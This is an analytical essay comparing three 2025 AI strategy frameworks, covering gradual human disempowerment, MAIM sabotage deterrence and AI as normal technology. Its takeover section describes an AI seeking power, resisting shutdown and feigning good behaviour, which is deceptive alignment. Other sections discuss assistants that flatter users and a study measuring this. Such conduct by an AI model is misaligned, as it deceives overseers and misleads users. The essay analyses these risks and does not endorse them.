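# Three 2025 frameworks for AI strategy: Gradual Disempowerment, Superintelligence Strategy and AI as Normal Technology

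## The situation in early 2025 and the ideas the three texts share

Between January and April 2025, three groups of authors published general accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society and how governments and researchers should respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treated the most capable AI as a matter of national security and expected rival states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected it to change society over decades and stay under human control.

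The three accounts contradict each other, even on practical policy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists by guarding chips and models, which they call nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject this policy.

### The setting, November 2024 to April 2025

Until the autumn of 2024, companies improved large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly by training bigger ones on more text. OpenAI then released o1, the first prominent "reasoning model". Such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding the chains that end in a correct result. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published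 R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. The release was awkward for the US government, which had restricted the sale of the best AI chips to China for more than two years.

Other companies followed quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a "hybrid reasoning model" and specified that OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 was its largest non-reasoning model. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later remarked that hardly anyone was using the "thinking" models nearly a year after they first came out. People who worried about fast technical progress could therefore find evidence of it in these months, while others could point to slow uptake.

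Some American officials already saw AI as a race with China. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose role is only to advise Congress, submitted its annual report, which all twelve members had voted to approve. The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating to give the project's supplies top priority in defence procurement. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Its members were still pressing the idea in February 2025, when Axios (2025)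 interviewed two of them and found a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China, but little intention in Congress or the White House to regulate the industry.

On 20 January, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked 78 of the previous administration's orders and memoranda through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). One of them was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Joe Biden's order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to produce an action plan within 180 days and to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order.

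According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, an analysis published the following day, repealing the 2023 order changed little in itself, because agencies had essentially finished its tasks before Trump took office. The review mattered more, especially the revision of the rules on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The new order also left open the future of the AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for work on the risks of advanced models.

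The international mood shifted in the same direction. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and a second meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024. France called the third, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and "action" meant adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the think tank CSIS. More than 60 governments, including China's, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, as Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). At about the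 same time, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

These events explain some of the three texts better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues respond directly to the commission's proposed Manhattan Project, objecting that China would not sit idle while the United States built it, and offer their own strategy instead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "shrill" rhetoric about an arms race with China, but they trace the division of opinion that concerns them to 2024 and a fight over an AI safety bill in California. Kulveit and colleagues were responding to a research literature, and their argument hardly depends on who governs in Washington. The timing of the three texts is therefore partly a coincidence, though the events of winter 2024–25 probably increased interest in such proposals. The approach of the previous two years had relied on safety summits, government testing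 institutes and the Biden order, and within three weeks the United States had revoked the order and declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### Authors and publication

Jan Kulveit, of the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, contributed equally to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann of the ACS group and ARIA, a British research funding agency; Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus; and two machine-learning researchers, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. They posted the paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in January 2025. In July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published an eleven-page version as a "position paper", a category for papers that argue for a view. This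 version had a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and almost the same abstract. In this literature, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.

*Superintelligence Strategy* had better-known authors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The policy paper has a standard version and a longer "expert version", which the center recommended to policy professionals. Hendrycks and his co-authors posted the expert version on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April.

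The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published the third text, *AI as Normal Technology*, the next day. Its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are computer scientists at Princeton University who had until then written mostly about exaggerated claims for present-day AI, in a book and a newsletter both titled *AI Snake Oil*. The essay is unusual in that it sets out a worldview and deliberately omits point-by-point replies to objections. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it had more influence than anything either of them had done before. They renamed the newsletter after the essay and began to expand the essay into a book, planned for 2027.

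### Four terms

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Such a system would outperform people in weapons research, business strategy and almost all other intellectual work by a margin comparable to that of the best chess programs over the best human players. In chess, the gap is so large that a person teamed with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make this point about chess, think few real tasks resemble chess. They regard the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent and think AI systems should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

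Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a misaligned robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, following the command literally but not as its owner intended. They use the term only for AI systems and the intentions of the people who build or use them. Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to whole societies. They consider an economy, culture or state aligned to the extent that it tends to produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences. A society could therefore drift out of alignment in this wider sense even if all its AI systems obeyed their owners.

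Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for the fully autonomous case, in which a large population of AIs designs its successors without human researchers. They imagine making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which in theory would match the output of a million researchers who never stop working. Their argument would hold with a much smaller gain, since a tenfold overall speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year. If the rounds came fast enough and their gains did not soon level off, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase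 gradually, without a single moment at which recursion begins.

Diffusion, finally, is the spread of a technology's use through a society. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from invention (a new method, such as the language model), innovation (a product built on the method) and adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use the product). Diffusion may also require firms to reorganise, and norms and laws to change. In their example, electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants until they redesigned the buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

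### The sudden takeover

Research on the dangers of AI had for years centred on one story, and each of the three texts takes a position on it. Hendrycks and colleagues quote an early form of it from Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once a machine could match people it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In the modern version, roughly, an AI system improves very quickly, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, until it far exceeds human abilities, but its developers have failed to give it quite the goal they intended. The standard illustration, which Narayanan and Kapoor retell, is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. It also has a reason to behave well while its developers can still shut it down; researchers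 call this deceptive alignment. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly, and nobody can reverse the outcome.

Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one such ending, in which an AI hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons, but they present it only as a simplified baseline. Both Kulveit's group and Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who calls this type of existential risk "decisive". She contrasts it with an "accumulative" type, in which smaller harms slowly weaken society's institutions until a shock causes a collapse.

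Like the takeover story, Kulveit and colleagues' account ends with humanity permanently losing control, but it doesn't require a jump in capabilities, deception or an AI that seeks power. In their view, it is enough for companies, governments and individuals to replace people with cheaper or better machines, each for sensible local reasons.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a sudden takeover could happen. They write that if people started a "full-throttle" intelligence recursion with present safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default". But they focus on states more than on the AI itself. A state whose rival is building superintelligence is in danger whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control, so it has grounds to intervene before either happens.

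Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first step of the story, the "fast takeoff", and doubt the later ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They think an AI as literal-minded as the paperclip maximizer would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They worry more about people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and they ask policymakers to build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which limits the comparison with Hendrycks and colleagues.

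| Text | Main danger | Actor it addresses | Chief remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | Slow, permanent loss of human influence | Researchers across many disciplines | Measuring and protecting human influence |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | One state's bid for dominance through AI | Great powers, above all the United States | Deterrence by the threat of sabotage |
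| *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Systemic harms such as inequality and concentrated power | Policymakers and regulators | Resilience |

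## Gradual Disempowerment: losing influence without an AI takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A company needs workers and a government needs taxpayers, so each has to offer something in return. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears, and the authors expect the deliberate controls to weaken with it.

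The idea has forerunners. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) described a society that keeps getting better at pursuing what it can measure while losing hold of what people want. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classified harms to society, including some that no single company intends. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk is a related idea, and Hendrycks and colleagues briefly describe a similar process, which they call "erosion of control".

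### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case as a chain:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests tolerably well at present.
2. Votes and consumer choices keep them that way, and so does their dependence on human labour and thought.
3. A system that depends less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI systems will take over many key roles, partly because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly than people do, and this widens any gap between the instructions and human interests.
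5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, and in the extreme case the species could die out.

The argument in Gradual Disempowerment does not depend on present institutions being just. Economies pollute and states go to war, but on the whole, the human population has grown under them, and people have become richer and live longer.

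The argument depends mostly on the claim that people would lose control over institutions that no longer needed them. A vote would count for less once the voter's work had no value, presumably because laws do not enforce themselves. A government that ignored an election today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders, all from people whose cooperation it needs. Pensioners are an apparent counterexample, since many states treat them generously though they do little paid work, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No one has yet observed a modern state that could do without the labour of nearly all its citizens, so the claim rests on reasoning and partial comparisons.

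### The economy, culture and the state

Measured by income, payments for labour make up about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States. Measured by spending, consumers account for about 70%. Ordinary people influence the economy in both ways, because employers need their work and their purchases determine what is worth producing. Workers replaced by earlier machines could move to tasks that machines did badly, but AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave few such tasks.

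People could lose influence without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps slower, more expensive people in its workforce, or in charge of its decisions, loses business to one that doesn't. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI, after which the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. How soon this could happen depends on how quickly AI is adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow.

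People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy produces 100 units of output a year and people receive 60 of them as income. AI then raises output to 1,000 units and people's income to 120. Their income has doubled, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 12%, so producers have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit's group call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could follow if whoever commands the other 880 units outbids them for land and energy. If the cost of housing, food and heating rose from 30 units to 130, people could no longer afford it, despite their higher income. The example assumes that people don't effectively direct the 880 units, which critics dispute.

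Culture has also depended on people because, until recently, an idea could spread only if they repeated it, wrote it down or taught it to their children. A belief that ruined its believers therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on material themselves, so an idea no longer needs people to spread it, and one that harms them could spread anyway. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, accepts this point in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but rejects much of the rest of the argument.

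Davidson thinks demand would still protect people because they would remain the consumers of culture. Those who chose books, films and AI companions that helped them flourish would visibly do better than those who did not, so others would copy them. But culture also shapes what consumers want. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, that output would partly shape people's tastes, so those tastes could hardly serve as an independent check on it.

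The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd or that clerks will ignore a decree. A government that collected its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for administration, surveillance and defence, would depend less on people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so has less need to tax its citizens or bargain with them. The comparison understates the change in one respect, because AI could replace soldiers and officials, while oil revenue can only pay them.

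### Redistribution and the evidence from oil states

People who lose influence in one of these systems might use another to win it back. Most obviously, voters who have lost their wages could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would make people rely on the state, so a policy that protects them economically could leave them more exposed to political failures. People with their own wages can support parties, newspapers or unions that oppose the government. Under this policy, their income would depend on the government's continued goodwill at a time when it no longer needs their labour or taxes. Companies that profit from AI would meanwhile have money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

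Democracies already redistribute a great deal, and voters who lived on public payments would have strong reason to defend those payments. Whether they could depends on how governments behave when their revenue does not come from their citizens. Political scientists have studied this for decades in oil-producing countries, and many have found that oil wealth makes a transition from authoritarian rule to democracy less likely.

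Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the finding. Most earlier studies compared countries with one another over fairly short periods. But countries with and without oil may differ in many other lasting ways, such as their colonial history, that could explain their politics. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and examined whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. They wrote in their 2008 draft that such dependence "is not associated with the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to democracy".

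Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, split the same data by period. They agreed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced "resource curse" from about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil until the governments of developing countries captured it in the 1970s, and oil helped autocrats stay in power only after that. Andersen and Ross argued that Haber and Menaldo had missed the change partly because they assumed that oil and democracy had been related in the same way for 200 years.

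A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

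This supports the rentier comparison, though less directly than Kulveit's group need, because the research mostly explains why autocracies survive, while their argument depends on established democracies decaying. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The history of the 1970s also suggests that it matters who receives the money. If AI profits stayed with private companies, the nearest parallel might be the earlier period, when Andersen and Ross found little sign of a curse. A state that owned the leading AI companies, or taxed them heavily to pay its citizens an income, would look more like the oil states of the 1980s. So the remedy democracies would most naturally choose might also create the conditions for a curse, unless strong institutions were in place first.

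### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson makes a more basic objection to the economic argument. If human labour became worthless, people would lose their wages, but the income would still go to the people who own companies, data centres and land. AIs might earn wages, but since anyone can run more copies of an AI, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running it. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. On this view, the 880 units in the illustration belong to shareholders. The result would be extreme inequality among people, some of whom would still be in charge.

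Kulveit and colleagues cite the decline of England's landed aristocracy, whose political dominance faded as more wealth came from industry and trade instead of land. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, but he has no real say in how ministers spend them. These precedents show that formal rights can outlast real power. Similarly, a shareholder who cannot follow what the AI managers are doing may collect dividends without directing anything, and ownership itself depends on a state that enforces it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and English kings gave up much of theirs only after a civil war and the overthrow of James II. Neither case is good evidence that all human groups could lose power at once, or that they would do so without resisting.

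The leaders of the main states and AI companies would also have AI advisers. Davidson argues that if researchers had solved alignment, these advisers would truthfully warn the leaders that current policies were leading to disaster. Only a few dozen people might need to agree to change those policies, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Because the process would be gradual, they would have time to react and better AI to help them.

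How reassuring this is depends on whom the adviser serves. A ministry's AI would probably follow the ministry's interests, which may differ from the minister's and differ even more from the public's. If it obeyed the minister personally instead, it could help turn a republic into a dictatorship. Good advice also does not remove competition. A company director may understand that handing decisions to AI is dangerous for everyone and still do it, because a rival will. Rivals who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right.

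Davidson found one gradual disempowerment scenario more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies across several rival blocs sell assistants that flatter users and play down long-term risks, because customers prefer them. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and deploy less of the technology, so their share of the economy shrinks. The scenario requires AI to remain somewhat misaligned without seeking power, and Davidson doubts this would last. Fairly well-aligned systems would help researchers align the next ones better, while badly misaligned systems might sabotage that work, which is the familiar risk of an AI takeover.

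He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, his colleague Rose Hadshar likewise warned that gradual changes, as well as deliberate coups, could give a small elite control over the world's political and economic decisions. The mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' paper explain that outcome well. They explain much less clearly how the elite itself would lose control, and the claim of an existential risk to humanity as a whole depends on that step.

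### The missing opposition

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticised the argument on sociological grounds. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Such passivity has little support in history. People interpret a new technology, form movements for or against it, and change its course, and different political systems adopt it at different speeds.

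Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off a sudden break in social life, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. In the same way, a bank with sound accounts fails when customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Expectations about AI might therefore cause gradual change to branch, reverse or give way to open conflict.

Not all of this applies to Kulveit's group. The explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" comes from a different model, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, that Jedlička discusses alongside theirs. A pause in AI progress would also only delay gradual disempowerment if AI eventually became cheaper than people at most work. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance through politics or culture, but doubt that it would succeed. However, they don't adequately address its timing. Workers can strike to stop the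 process while employers still need them, and in a slow transition that period could last for years.

### What researchers have measured

Labour's share of national income is the most obvious statistic to watch, but it would be hard to interpret. In the United States it fell noticeably in the 2000s, long before modern AI chatbots, and economists have blamed globalisation, automation and the market power of large companies. A further fall would show that wages were shrinking relative to profits, but not whether AI was the cause or who controlled the profits. A stable share would not refute the argument either, because the argument mainly concerns AI that is better than people at most jobs.

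*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on how people delegate personal decisions to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the team mostly measured the potential for such harm.

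One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. In 0.076% of conversations, the potential to distort someone's picture of reality was severe, typically because Claude had confirmed a user's suspicions or grand ideas about themselves. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

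The third kind of potential harm, to a person's actions, is the closest to a measure of delegation. The team examined 13,172 conversations in which the potential for this harm was moderate or worse. Users most often asked for complete scripts, such as a message to a partner, and appeared to send them unchanged. In 0.018% of all conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their values, and some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". That figure is probably too low, because people who regret sending a message seldom return to tell the chatbot.

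To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. New models may explain the rise, but so may changes in who gives feedback or in how much people confide. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they seemed to have acted against their own values. This offers some support for Davidson's scenario, in which customers like assistants that serve them badly. However, in a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer did not strongly favor or discourage disempowering answers.

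The study provides little evidence about the loss of influence over institutions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. Yet AI is replacing human labour and thought on a large scale in software, and the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on such replacement. A programmer who hands over all the coding and is happy with the result does not count as disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition. They suggest, but have not tested, a link between disempowerment in their sense and the loss of influence over institutions: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work reflects human values less well, so will a growing share of important work.

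### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. First, researchers should develop measures of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics, and agree in advance on what would count as a warning sign. Second, governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of some decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. Cultural norms that value human agency could support these measures. Third, to strengthen people's control, they suggest better democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete. Fourth, they propose research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values.

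Measurement looks the most feasible, since a government or university can begin without waiting for its rivals. Mandatory oversight is harder because it puts whoever adopts it first at a disadvantage, and the pressure to avoid such disadvantages is the source of the problem. Davidson also disputes the aim, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI were truly aligned, it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions over to it. Gradual Disempowerment acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be sufficient.

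## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do offer a plan, though mainly for a different danger. They worry that one state will try to dominate all the others by building superintelligence first. They call such complete dominance a strategic monopoly, and expect fear of it to produce a standoff named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

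### The argument

1. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could threaten the survival of every rival.
2. A state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone, itself included.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and large AI projects are vulnerable enough for them to do so.
4. A state that foresees this has little reason to make the attempt.

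The first step in the argument is that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons protect even a weaker state if some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. Superintelligence would speed up all military research, and that research might produce ways to locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or to shoot down the missiles that survived.

Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank IAPS, doubt this step in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think China is only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model, and they expect nuclear states to be able to protect their arsenals. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to these and other critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which argues that a fully autonomous "intelligence recursion" could turn a lead of a few months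 into an overwhelming one. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement being fast.

The third step depends on the size of the targets. The biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies, disloyal employees and hackers could still reach a buried one.

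### The escalation ladder

The possible attacks form a ladder of escalation. It starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage of an AI's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical strikes on data centres, to wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want each side to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

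Several other measures would make the standoff more stable. States could build large data centres far from cities and open them to inspection so that rivals don't have to rely on spying. Inspectors would try to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that only run consumer services. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections, reading code on site and reporting only whether a facility had followed the rules.

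States would also agree not to fortify their projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they proposed to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

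Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. If AI made states richer and relations between them improved, the states could jointly supervise a slow recursion, in which AI develops better AI, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an improvement on three existing proposals. One of these, the hands-off strategy, would lift all restrictions on AI developers, chips and models. They reject it because terrorists could use the resulting AI systems and because attackers often have the advantage. For example, a virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power grids and waterworks run software that goes unpatched for years. Few people want to lift every restriction, and even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose nonproliferation, do not.

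A voluntary moratorium would halt development once AI showed hazardous abilities such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want those abilities and that rivals would suspect each other of continuing in secret. They also reject the monopoly strategy, the "Manhattan Project" proposed by the U.S.-China commission, because satellites would easily spot the facility and a rival could attack it before the project succeeded.

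The objection to a moratorium also applies to MAIM, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival has broken a treaty will find it equally hard to tell when to attack.

### How likely must sabotage be to succeed?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a state gains 100 if its project succeeds, loses 20 if rivals stop it, and gets 0 if it never tries. If *p* is the chance that rivals stop it, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 100 − 120*p*. The threat of sabotage then deters the state only if *p* exceeds 100/120, or about 83%. If the state lost 100 instead of 20 when stopped, the threshold would drop to 50%.

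| Illustrative case | Success | Failure | Holding back | Threat deters if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals destroy only the project | 100 | −20 | 0 | 83% |
| Rivals also inflict wider damage | 100 | −100 | 0 | 50% |
| Holding back also forfeits the project | 100 | −20 | −20 | 100% (never) |
| Wider damage, but a rival may win the race | 100 | −100 | −50 | 75% |

The case in which holding back forfeits the project comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the paper. They pointed out that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme rivals destroy, so it may as well try. The last row reflects an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025)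 argues that a state has an extremely strong motive to continue if it expects a rival to reach superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state determined to build it would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Rivals could also reserve their most severe threats for the riskiest methods, and so steer the state towards safer ones. These benefits are more modest than the stalemate the original paper describes, although Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences.

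The table also understates the case for MAIM by assuming that a successful project stays under control. If leaders saw an even chance of losing control and valued that outcome at −100, an unsabotaged attempt would be worth zero on average, and even a weak threat would deter it. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

#### Hidden progress

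To stop a project, a rival has to discover it in time, decide to act and do enough damage. If each step independently had a 90% chance of happening, the combined chance would be about 73%, which is too low to deter in the first case above.

Detection may be the weakest part of MAIM. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might conceal data centres or spread the work among many sites. Even if rivals can see a project, they may not be able to tell how dangerous its AI has become.

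Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say creates this risk with or without MAIM. They may be right, though a threat of sabotage still fails if rivals can't see what they are supposed to attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the reasoning circular because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, and they can't make a credible threat without already knowing what the other side is doing.

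Later evidence suggests that inspection would be difficult. METR, an outside evaluator with unusually good access, tried to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were highly uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign intelligence service would probably see less than METR did.

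#### Unclear red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, the intelligence recursion. MIRI thinks this line is far too late, because the step from ordinary automated programming to a decisive advantage might be very short. Developers could also approach the line by "salami slicing", automating a little more of their research each month without giving rivals an obvious moment to respond.

On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company could move from 80% to 90% automated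 research unnoticed, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

AI companies have begun to discuss limits that are easier to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned of drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies also rarely publish it, so a rival government would need access or a good deal of trust.

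#### Escalation to war

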